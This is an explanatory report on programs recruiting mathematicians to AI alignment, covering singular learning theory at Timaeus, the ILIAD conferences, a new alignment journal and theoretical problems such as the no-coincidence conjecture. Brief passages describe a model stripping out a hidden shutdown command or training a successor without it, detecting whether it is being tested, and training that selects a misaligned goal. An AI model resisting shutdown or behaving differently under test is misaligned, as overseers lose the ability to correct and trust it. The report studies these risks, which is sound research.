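The summit's organizers began planning a permanent organization in June 2023, the month the summit opened. Van Wingerden and colleagues announced it that October as Timaeus. Murfet became research director and Hoogland executive director, while van Wingerden ran operations and Gietelink Oldenziel handled outreach. The group had a $142,000 grant, had just hired its first research assistants, and worked remotely. One of its two advisers was David Dalrymple, later a lead drafter of the position paper on guaranteed safe AI.

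In a review of its 2024 work, Timaeus reported a team of eight and about $2.5 million for the coming year. In 2026 its leaders joined UK AISI's alignment researchers to found Resolution, the nonprofit that Hoogland presented in Seoul. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its only funder so far is Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

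Three of the summit's four organizers were still working together three years later, which meets the one-year test for a lasting collaboration. The summit may not have contributed much to this, though, because they were already a team when it began.

### Who moved and who only helped

In the 2023 announcement, van Wingerden and colleagues also named thirteen collaborators, five of them doctoral students at Melbourne. The table covers Murfet and six of those collaborators.

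| Person | Position in October 2023 | Later involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Mathematician, Melbourne | Gave up tenure to direct research at Timaeus, then cofounded Resolution |
| Edmund Lau | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Joined UK AISI and helped lead its call for research in learning theory |
| Susan Wei | Statistician, Melbourne | Moved to Monash University, co-wrote papers with Timaeus and co-organized a program in Sydney |
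| Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Postdoc in mathematics, Amsterdam | Co-wrote a position paper with the group and lectured in Sydney |
| Rohan Hitchcock | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Lectured in Sydney on sampling |
| Will Troiani | Doctoral student, Melbourne and Paris | Lectured in Sydney on the geometry of programs |
| Calin Lazaroiu | Mathematical physicist, Madrid and Bucharest | None visible in the Sydney program or in the main papers described below |

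Murfet is the only established academic here who clearly changed careers. Wei and Pepin Lehalleur contributed from university posts. Most of the others were already near Murfet in Melbourne, so Pepin Lehalleur, an algebraic geometer in another country, is better evidence that the theory can attract mathematicians from outside that group. Lau's move may matter most for the field's size, since he went from studying SLT to helping a government funder decide what kinds of learning theory to ask for.

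Later in 2023, the group ran a retreat in Amsterdam in September, a hackathon in Melbourne in October and the Oxford conference in November, along with online sessions where junior researchers could present their work. The modular addition experiment that won over one of the summit's doubters was a hackathon project. In 2024 the group took part in ILIAD, a broader conference on alignment theory, and helped organize the first Australian AI Safety Forum. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told Filan that by then Murfet and his students were concentrating on the theory while Timaeus tried to apply it to larger models.

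### Measuring the learning coefficient by sampling

To apply SLT to a language model, researchers first had to measure a quantity from the theory in one. *Timaeus's First Four Months* (Hoogland, 2024) listed this among the group's main uncertainties. Nobody can work out the right coordinates by hand for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and others developed a way to estimate the coefficient by sampling.

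The quantity they estimate is the local learning coefficient, which describes the loss around one particular setting of the weights. The sampler starts at the trained weights, w*, and takes small steps like those of ordinary training, but with random noise added. The noise makes the weights wander, while a pull toward w* is supposed to keep them nearby. The researchers average the loss L over the places the sampler visits and compute

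estimated λ = nβ × (average L nearby − L at w*).

Here n is the number of data points, and β controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss. If many nearby settings work almost as well as w*, the sampler finds low losses easily and the estimate is small.

With nβ = 1,000 and ignoring the pull, the sampler's average excess loss for the two-parameter regular model, where K = w1² + w2², is 0.001, which gives an estimate of 1. For the one-parameter model with K = w⁴, the average is 0.00025 and the estimate is 1/4. Both estimates match the exact values of λ.

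Timaeus found that in large models, a few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent estimates. This made the method computationally practical, although consistent estimates can still be wrong.

### A small transformer learns in stages

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the method on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They estimated its learning coefficient at many points in training and used plateaus in the resulting curve to divide training into five stages. Then they checked whether the model had learned anything recognizable in each stage.

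In the first stage of training, the small transformer learned which word fragments tend to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer sequences and began to use information about position. The third and fourth stages produced the two parts of the induction mechanism, one of the two main examples in the summit's agenda. Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. In a second small transformer, trained on regression problems, the learning coefficient showed clear boundaries between stages that standard measures of the loss's curvature did not.

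The experiment gave less support to the idea that sudden transitions organize training. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief plateaus between them. They also had to use the local learning coefficient outside its mathematical definition, which applies only at a minimum of the loss, because a network halfway through training usually isn't at one. Their estimates of it were stable when the pull toward w* was strong enough.

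According to Timaeus, in a later experiment on similar regression transformers, some networks first learned a general method that worked on new problems, then replaced it with one specialized to their training problems. The specialized method was more accurate on those problems but had a higher learning coefficient. The free energy formula predicts this order. This experiment is more interesting for alignment because early tests of such a network would be a poor guide to its later behavior.

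### Finding a circuit

Researchers can learn little about what happens inside a network from a single number for the whole network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced a version of the local learning coefficient for individual components. To estimate it, researchers let the sampler change only one component's weights and hold the rest fixed. They can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

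They applied this to attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. The heads' curves looked alike early in training and then separated according to what each head did. On code, the values for the induction heads jumped and moved apart. Further analysis showed that one of these heads had specialized in syntax and punctuation.

The refined coefficient also helped the group find what it calls the multigram circuit, which handles nested punctuation, such as a quotation mark that opens inside parentheses and has to close before they do. Hoogland told Filan that heads in both layers first memorized short sequences. One form of the refined coefficient then began to fall in the first layer while it was still rising in the second, as if information were moving from one to the other. The researchers followed up by switching off the connections between particular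 heads and found that the second layer had come to depend on the first.

They used the coefficient to decide where to look, then confirmed what they found with the older technique of switching parts off. The coefficient is still useful, because even a small network has too many combinations of components to test them all. Hoogland said the group did not yet fully understand the model.

### Compression

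In 2025 the group connected SLT to description length, an older way of measuring complexity. Suppose a sender wants to transmit data to someone who knows a network's design but not its weights. The sender can first send the weights, rounded to some precision, and then use the network to encode the data compactly. Finer rounding makes the weights take longer to describe but shortens the encoded data.

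*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a code of this kind whose length exceeds the ideal by the complexity penalty in the free energy formula, up to bounded terms. With 10,000 data points, this penalty is about 13.3 bits for the small regular model in the earlier comparison and 3.4 bits for the small singular one.

They then studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher estimated learning coefficients needed finer rounding. The relation was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit), though the fit left out some of the saved copies.

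Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues offered this as an independent check on their estimates. The check is fairly weak because both quantities rose during the part of training used for the fit, which makes a close fit easier to get. The fit would also still be a straight line if every estimate were too high by the same factor. Urdshals and colleagues concede that their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

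### A mouse that goes to the wrong corner

Developers increasingly train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior instead of giving them correct answers to imitate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended Watanabe's formula to this setting by replacing loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible. The theorem requires that no result, however lucky, can exceed the best expected result, which is true of a game in which every move has a fixed effect.

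Their test was a game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. A network trained on this mixture typically went through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top-left corner and took the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese.

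Regret dropped sharply at each change while the estimated learning coefficient rose. The coefficient averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third across 25 networks. The researchers chose the game's settings to maximize the number of runs that showed both changes. With other settings, some networks skipped the middle phase.

If training had stopped in that phase, the mouse would have had the wrong goal, even though it often reached the cheese. If the final policy's regret is 0.01 lower than the corner-seeking policy's, the measured coefficients imply that the theory's idealized learner would prefer the corner-seeking policy until it had seen about 250,000 episodes. Elliott and colleagues argue that a misaligned policy could be selected in the same way whenever it is simple enough and training is limited. The game illustrates this mechanism well but can't show how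 often the mechanism operates in large AI systems, where the simplest policy may be a good one.

### Six weeks in Sydney

The group's largest attempt to reach other mathematicians since the summit was the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, held from November 3 to December 12, 2025. Murfet and Wei organized it with Geordie Williamson, a pure mathematician at the University of Sydney. The institute explained that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". A main aim of the program was to find questions that could guide them.

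The program covered much more than SLT. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, gave seven lectures on subjects including how to learn when no available hypothesis is exactly right. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University and DeepMind presented AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideal agent in an unknown environment. Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo lectured on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program.

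Olah spoke about interpretability, Shafi Goldwasser about using cryptography to build trust, and Peter Bartlett of Berkeley about gradient descent. About a dozen of the thirty or so listed sessions came from people already connected with Timaeus.

Between the lectures, the organizers scheduled question sessions and informal talks. Murfet questioned Lau about UK AISI's view of the research landscape, and Beba Cibralic, a researcher at RAND, took questions on policy. Another session was called "Making sense of alignment agendas". These sessions probably served the program's aim better than more mathematics would have, because newcomers could ask which problems mattered before spending a year on one.

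It is hard to say whether the program met its aim. The institute published descriptions of the talks and some recordings, but its account doesn't include a list of guiding questions or the number of mathematicians who came. Two of the clearest research results on the schedule came from work that began before the program. Lau's paper on compression was already public, and Elliott presented a team's ongoing reinforcement learning work. Any collaboration that started in Sydney could have reached one year in November 2026 at the earliest.

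### What researchers elsewhere have found

Use of the learning coefficient has spread beyond the people who met in 2023. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to networks that suddenly begin to generalize long after memorizing their training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains it to a wider audience. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives limits on its size. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Watanabe and Miki Aoyagi were calculating learning coefficients before alignment researchers took an interest.

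The most thorough test comes from three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets to complete. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as the circuit for the task by removing or altering parts of the model and watching its predictions. This gave them an account of the mechanism that did not depend on SLT.

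The results of the two approaches partly agreed. At the end of training, removing components with higher estimated learning coefficients tended to change the model's predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not mapped the circuit.

They also found that the usual sampler moved each weight in this model by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. When a pull was strong enough to keep the sampler close, the result reflected only the pull. Ji and colleagues so kept their own samples in a region where the predictions barely changed. There, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the typical correction for finer geometry was about 0.03%.

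This weakens the case for SLT in particular. Curvature, an older and simpler tool, can detect many of the directions in which a network's weights are free to move. SLT is most distinctive at points like the center of the cross, where curvature gives the wrong answer, but Ji and colleagues found little sign of such geometry near Pythia-1B's weights.

Yet the estimates from the sampler that strayed tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was, and none of the strictly local measurements did. So Timaeus's estimates may contain useful information about a network without measuring the quantity in Watanabe's theorems. This result comes from one model on one artificial task, but anyone using the method on large models now needs to show how far the sampler moved.

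### Does the theory describe real training?

The group's own choices have largely confirmed the reviewer's criticism that the 2023 agenda put too much weight on phase transitions. Hoogland told Filan that studying development was only part of the work. Researchers could also study how the geometry around a trained network changes with the data, which bears directly on how the network will behave in new situations.

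The reviewer's other main objection, that SLT describes Bayesian learning and not gradient descent, is harder to answer. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) replied that a direct theory of gradient descent is very difficult, so the group uses Bayesian learning as an idealized model and tests its predictions on real networks. He admitted that this leaves a gap. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes the same approach and cites several experiments that support it.

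This is a respectable way to do science, and physicists often work with idealizations they know to be false. But the predictions so far have not been very demanding. Researchers had seen networks learn in stages before anyone applied SLT to them, and it is unsurprising that a network becomes more complex as it learns to do more. Predicting when a network will switch from one solution to another would be a sharper test, but that requires establishing how training steps correspond to the n in the formula. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between their theorem and gradient descent an open challenge.

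In Sydney, Hitchcock worked on part of the problem. He studied how long a sampler stays in one region before escaping, and derived formulas for two special classes of loss function. This is a good example of a question that a mathematician can work on and whose answer is needed for the alignment application.

### What alignment has gained

Hoogland's case for the practical value of SLT starts from the view that the usual alignment techniques are ordinary training methods with different data, and that alignment therefore comes down to choosing the right data. Two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, so he thinks developers need to know what internal structure the data will produce.

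*Patterning* (2026) tries to turn this into a method. Researchers first measure susceptibilities, which describe how a network's internal structure responds to small changes in its training data. They then work backward from the structure they want to the data that should produce it.

The same method could also make AI systems more capable, as Gleave worried in 2023. Hoogland's argument strengthens this concern, because if alignment and capability training differ only in their data, a better way of choosing data helps with both. Van Wingerden and colleagues acknowledged the risk when they announced Timaeus. They argued that scientists would become interested in AI's dangers anyway, and that the more important questions were when those scientists would start contributing and what they would work on.

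So far the benefit to safety is mostly potential. In its review of 2024, Timaeus conceded that confirming SLT's predictions did not show that the theory would make AI safer. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months. One project examined how far a thief could compress a model's weights, since a smaller file is easier to smuggle out. A related paper on compression, published in October 2025, reports measurements on open models but no new protection for a leading one.

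In 2026, Resolution's founders acknowledged that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory, including Timaeus, had yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. They also think SLT can supply only part of what alignment needs. It might help developers decide when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for. They hope Irving's work on scalable oversight will provide that target.

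## The case for a recurring open meeting: the ILIAD conferences

A mathematician who comes to alignment through SLT and then loses interest in that theory has no obvious place to go next. People who favor a recurring open meeting think outsiders stay in a field that has a regular conference covering several theories and somewhere to publish. They can then switch approaches and keep working on alignment, and they know when they will next see the people best able to criticize their work.

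ILIAD, an annual conference in Berkeley on the mathematics of alignment, is an attempt to provide all this.

### Three summers in Berkeley

*Announcing ILIAD* (2024) listed five planned tracks. Hoogland led the one on SLT, and Paul Riechers led one on computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics. Tom Everitt's track covered causal incentives, which involves using causal models to work out what an agent has reason to do. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann led the agent foundations track, which used decision theory, economics and logic to study how agents reason and cooperate. John Wentworth led a track on how everything fits together.

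Participants could also propose and lead their own sessions. Kumar and some colleagues were collecting unsolved problems to present at the following year's meeting (Kumar, 2025, *contributing to an open problems list*). They already had questions from ARC and the causal incentives group, and Kumar asked the guaranteed safe AI mailing list to add some on formal verification.

About 120 people came to the first conference, which began on August 28, 2024. More than 100 came to the second, ODYSSEY, in August 2025. According to ILIAD's 2026 announcement, the organizers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third, AENEID, in August 2026. They have also added month-long courses and a research fellowship, according to Iliad's announcement of its fall 2026 programs.

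Tickets were free each year, and the organizers offered some people help with travel and lodging. Anyone could apply, and people the organizers didn't know could get in, but in 2024 there were many more applications than places.

Only a few of the eleven speakers announced for 2024 came from universities. James Crutchfield, who pioneered computational mechanics, is a physicist at the University of California, Davis. Murfet was still at Melbourne, and Fernando Rosas studies complex systems at the University of Sussex. Most of the others already worked on alignment professionally.

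### Beliefs inside a transformer

Computational mechanics began as a way to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used it to predict what a language model must keep track of. In one example, a source repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Someone who knows the rule but starts reading in the middle still has to work out where in the cycle the source is.

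At first, all three positions are equally likely. Suppose the reader sees a 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a random digit that came up 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is a two-thirds chance that a random digit comes next. If another 1 follows, that second 1 must be the random digit, so the next digit will be 0. The reader's three probabilities at any moment make up a belief state.

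A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next digit. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that must be 0 if the sequence began with 01, and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 if it began with 10. Shai and colleagues expected a model trained only to predict the next digit to keep track of this difference, even though the difference doesn't affect its next prediction, because a good predictor has to update its beliefs as more digits arrive.

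Mess3 is a random process with three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, given the sequence so far. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3 without giving it the hidden states. They then looked at its residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, which had 64 numbers at the last layer. They used linear regression to search this 64-dimensional space for a flat, two-dimensional slice that matched the predicted belief states, and the slice they found contained the fractal.

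A regression on so many numbers can find meaningless patterns, so they ran several checks. A regression fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fractal collapsed to the center of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and took shape gradually.

They then tried a process that produces two random bits followed by a bit that records whether the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the model's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This time the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. That fits the theory, because the last layer can discard information that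 isn't needed to predict the next bit.

If large language models work the same way, researchers might one day be able to read a model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, such as whether it is being tested. That is still a long way off, because the transformers studied were small and trained on artificial processes, and nobody knows the hidden states that generate ordinary text. Finding a belief in a model's activations also doesn't prove that it affects the model's output.

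The paper from this collaboration across institutions came out in May 2024, three months before the first ILIAD conference. Gietelink Oldenziel, a coauthor, helped organize ILIAD. The conference probably helped mainly by bringing the theory to people from other traditions, who could question Riechers and Shai in person.

### Nine papers in eight months

Academics and alignment researchers have complaints about each other, and ILIAD's organizers think many of them are justified. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that some academics find alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier research, and accuse alignment researchers of avoiding the strongest criticism. Some alignment researchers find academia slow and too impressed by credentials. They also think academics avoid the hard problems and are reluctant to criticize misleading work in public.

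Much of the more abstract work on alignment therefore appears on internet forums. A post can get comments within hours, but possibly none from experts. The organizers pointed out that game theory and cybernetics had each benefited from an early conference followed by a journal, and decided to try publishing proceedings.

The first issue gave some support to the complaint about slowness. It contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, although the organizers thought it should take two at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This is a particular problem at a conference that covers several theories, because an expert on SLT may know nothing about decision theory. Still, the organizers had worried most about getting enough submissions, and they did get enough. They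 also thought the overall quality was good.

For the second issue, they offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favorable. They planned to post submissions publicly during review and accept unsolicited reports from anyone. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) also promised authors a featured talk at ODYSSEY if their papers were provisionally accepted.

The most unusual change was the reviewer abstract. For another $100, one reviewer of each accepted paper would write a second abstract explaining its strengths, its weaknesses and who might want to read it. Authors could ask for changes or, if they still objected, withdraw the paper. The organizers had worried that this would cause arguments, but there were very few, according to an April 2026 post by the Alignment Journal, a project that grew out of the proceedings. The first reports came in promptly,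 though reviewers were slower to reply after the conference. The cost of the reviews averaged about $850 a paper, but the organizers had not yet paid anyone.

### What the second issue published

The Alignment Journal discusses three papers from the second issue but doesn't state how many the issue contains. One of them, *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025), shows what a theorist can contribute. It builds on a conjecture from ARC, Hilton's organization, about whether extremely unlikely behavior always has an explanation.

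ARC's version concerns random circuits that turn one string of 3n bits into another and can also run backward. Suppose one such circuit never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. When n is 5, there are 1,024 inputs ending in five zeros, and each has a 1-in-32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros. If the outputs were independent, fewer than one circuit in 100 trillion would have this property.

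The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has this very unlikely behavior, there is an explanation that a computer can check efficiently. The checker can make some mistakes, but it must reject every proposed explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is true, very unlikely behavior leaves some structure for interpretability researchers to find. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and some may be inside AI models.

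Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version for neural networks, which required random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They showed that sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights have this property exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs.

ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, fails this test because its average is about 0.40. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and further layers push it toward 1. Subtracting the average from ReLU's output makes the correlation shrink toward zero instead. The result applies to untrained networks, and for most functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth.

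An anonymous reviewer's abstract describes the result as useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results". Herrmann, who led the agent foundations track in 2024, was similarly frank about a paper by Demski on when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would choose to keep it instead of modifying itself. Herrmann recommends the paper to readers interested in evaluating decision theories, but warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that those hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. A newcomer from another field would struggle to get such advice from an ordinary abstract or a forum post's vote count.

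### A journal, eventually

MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a permanent journal in *An alignment journal coming soon*, and the team described the ILIAD conferences as a precursor to it. They expected the first submissions in April at the earliest. By September, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal and ILIAD share a parent organization, Principles of Intelligence, and ILIAD provides much of the journal's operational support.

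The journal should be more useful to academics than the proceedings were, because it will publish the permanent version of record, whereas a workshop paper does little for a career. Its editors want claims whose importance doesn't depend on a particular model or dataset, and they welcome negative results. The founders also plan to pay reviewers more than ODYSSEY offered. Under a draft scale, a reviewer would earn $600 for reviewing a 20-page paper within three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent review within two weeks that includes a reviewer abstract. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs at least $50,000 to produce.

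The journal's founders considered starting a conference with published papers instead, as is usual in machine learning, but decided against it because authors would have had to wait for a yearly deadline. A conference also makes it easy to recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers, but the founders want many reviewers from neighboring fields. Their decision complicates the case for a recurring meeting, which assumes that the conference and the place to publish belong together. ILIAD was evidently a good place to try out the idea of a journal, but the founders think the journal will work better if its schedule isn't tied to an annual conference.

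### Do outsiders stay?

Eight of the eleven speakers announced for 2024 also appeared on at least one list of confirmed attendees for 2025. Two of them, Crutchfield and Scott Garrabrant, were in the April announcement but not in the list of fourteen on the conference's own page, which Longterm Wiki has preserved, so they may have dropped out. Even without them, six out of eleven is a good return rate. But most of the people who returned, such as Hoogland, Shai and Riechers, already worked in alignment, so their attendance at a conference on alignment theory isn't surprising.

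Newcomers from universities would be a better test, but the fourteen included few of them. The page gives university affiliations only for Murfet, who was hardly a newcomer, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute. It also lists Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, without an affiliation. Neither DeDeo nor Polani was among the speakers announced for 2024, so it would be useful to know whether they came back in 2026, but that year's announcement doesn't name any attendees.

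The papers provide no clear case of a collaboration that began at ILIAD either. Dunbar and Aaronson are both at the University of Texas at Austin, and Demski wrote alone. Collaborations from the first two conferences have now had enough time to meet the one-year test, so the organizers could check whether any co-authors in either issue first met in Berkeley.

Critics can also object that the attendees are self-selected. The organizers announced all three conferences on LessWrong, which many professors never read. Free tickets don't help much with this, and finding a free week is a bigger obstacle for professors than the ticket price. The first two conferences took place in late August, when many American universities start their fall term. The third moved to the first week of August, which may have made it easier for academics to attend.

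Language can put outsiders off too. A reader of *An alignment journal coming soon* thought it seemed to address LessWrong rather than researchers in general, and cited phrases such as "credibly status-accruing". One of the team replied that this was how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. The exchange suggests that people who want to welcome academics can easily forget how they sound to outsiders.

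The journal has had more success attracting senior academics. Its editors and advisers include Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also works on AI safety at OpenAI. Conitzer, another adviser, spoke at the first Alignment Workshop in 2023. None of these four appears on ILIAD's published lists of speakers and attendees. The journal's founders presumably approached them directly, much as the organizers of an invitation-only workshop would.

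## Whether the field lacks people or well-posed problems

Organizers disagree, often without saying so, about whether alignment is mainly short of people or of well-posed problems, meaning problems stated precisely enough that researchers can tell when they have solved one. If the field lacks people, a meeting should persuade academics to work on alignment and put them in contact with researchers who already do, but if it lacks problems, the academics who are persuaded will have nothing to work on afterward.

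The older complaint was that the field had too few people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members, estimated that the world had 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people improving machine learning. On those figures, almost any new researcher would help. But the essay also criticized the choice of problems, complaining that many of the 300 were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models.

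In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team made a more careful case that people are scarce. It thought the field could have ten times as many theorists and still have enough known problems to occupy them. Most of these problems are independent, and a newcomer can understand one without mastering the whole plan. But the team also admitted that many problems on its list were "not concrete enough to work on yet". One was to define honesty mathematically, since debate currently aims at correct answers and a system can be honest but wrong. A theorist who takes this on first has to make the problem precise.

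### A theorist asks for problems

Aaronson gave *Theory and AI Alignment* as a remote talk to UK AISI's alignment workshop in October 2025. He had money, students and several years' experience in the field, but still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could do for alignment. Instead, he offered a collection of examples and asked his listeners to send him problems, so that his group could act as theory consultants to alignment researchers.

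This is good evidence that the field lacks more than people, because Aaronson needed neither persuading nor funding. UK AISI had published a long list of problems that summer, but presumably he wanted ones that were both precise and important, which are harder to find.

Aaronson gives an example of a problem that is not yet well posed. A developer could hide a shutdown command in a model's weights so well that even the model couldn't find it. But the model might surround itself with code that discards anything resembling such a command, or train a successor that doesn't have it. Developers would therefore want a command that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it wants to keep. Aaronson asked how anyone could even define this mathematically, and without a definition researchers have no theorem to prove.

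### The no-coincidence conjecture

Other problems in the talk are much more developed. Dunbar and Aaronson's ODYSSEY paper builds on Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, which grew out of an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. As Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains, Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

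Aaronson's version concerns a neural network that takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers. An output in which all n numbers are negative stands for a catastrophe. Given the network's weights, the task is to distinguish two cases:

- **NO:** the weights are random.
- **YES:** no input leads to catastrophe, so every input produces at least one positive number.

When n = 10, the network has about a million possible inputs. If the weights are random, each input has a 1-in-1,024 chance of giving ten negative numbers, so about a thousand inputs should be catastrophic. If the outputs on different inputs were independent, the chance of having no catastrophic inputs would be about one in 10^445. A network with none almost certainly has some structure that explains why.

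Anyone who finds a catastrophic input can prove that it exists by having others run the network on it. Proving that a network has no such input seems to require trying every input, and at n = 100 there are more than 10^60. Christiano conjectured that every network in the YES case has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. As in ARC's version for circuits, the checker must reject every proposed proof for 99% of random networks.

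If the conjecture holds for networks like the ones people use, an inspector with the right explanation could gain confidence that a model never does some terrible thing, without waiting for it to happen in a test. But the conjecture is only that the explanation exists, and finding it could still be very hard.

The "proof" is also weaker than an ordinary one, because the checker can accept it even when the claim is false. In the version for reversible circuits, the claim is that a circuit has no bad input, meaning an input that ends in n zeros and gives an output that also ends in n zeros. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n of its 3n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. It has roughly a 37% chance of having no bad input. Since the checker has to accept every circuit that has none, it would probably have to accept this structure as an explanation for every circuit built this way, and would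 be wrong about the other 63%. A checker that was never wrong would require NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that when networks like these avoid catastrophe, the reason will usually be impossible to disentangle. ARC's researchers believe it, but if it proved false, they might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense and change direction, so the problem is well worth a theorist's time.

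The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took several attempts to state the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It began with ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could deal with those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Many random circuits also give the same output whatever the input, so always getting a 1 is hardly a coincidence. Reversible circuits avoid both problems. ARC says it formulated the conjecture in 2023, but it published this statement only in 2025. The published problem soon attracted work without anyone having to hold a meeting. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* offered a proof that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

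### Where the question makes sense

Random neural networks can also end up giving nearly the same output for every input, depending on their activation function. Dunbar and Aaronson follow the correlation k between a network's signals on two different inputs. Each layer changes it from k to

c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …,

where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The constant c₀ is the square of the activation function's average over normally distributed inputs, divided by the average of its square. Unless that average is zero, even unrelated inputs therefore come out of each layer correlated.

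Suppose two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5. ReLU raises it to about 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two. If ReLU's average output is subtracted, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36. Tanh, another common function, needs no adjustment because its positive and negative values cancel out.

In a deep network with plain ReLU, almost every input gives the same n numbers, and at least one of them is very likely to be positive. It is therefore common for such a network to have no catastrophic input, and usually nobody could tell the YES case from the NO case. Aaronson and Dunbar, an undergraduate, found the networks for which Christiano's question is worth asking, though they did not answer it. That is a useful contribution if the field is held back by a lack of good questions.

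### Can a digest replace the training record?

Aaronson learned of a newer problem from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Researchers there want to monitor training because a finished model's weights might be so scrambled that inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the model would. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to note each new structure as training adds it to the weights. But a full record of training is enormous, so Neyman asked whether a short digest would work as well.

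He posed the question without mentioning neural networks. A function f turns a long string x, which stands for the training data and any random choices, into a shorter string f(x), which stands for the trained model. For instance, x might have n² bits and f(x) only n. Some properties depend only on f(x) but may be easy to compute only with x. He asked whether there is always a digest of x, not much longer than f(x) and easy to compute, that makes those properties easy to compute.

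Aaronson's possible counterexample uses modular exponentiation, the operation behind RSA encryption. The function f(x) is the remainder when b^x is divided by N, the product of two primes. If the primes are 3 and 11, b is 2, and x is 1,234,567, then N is 33 and the "model" f(x) is 29. One property we might want is the remainder when 5^x is divided by 33, which is 14.

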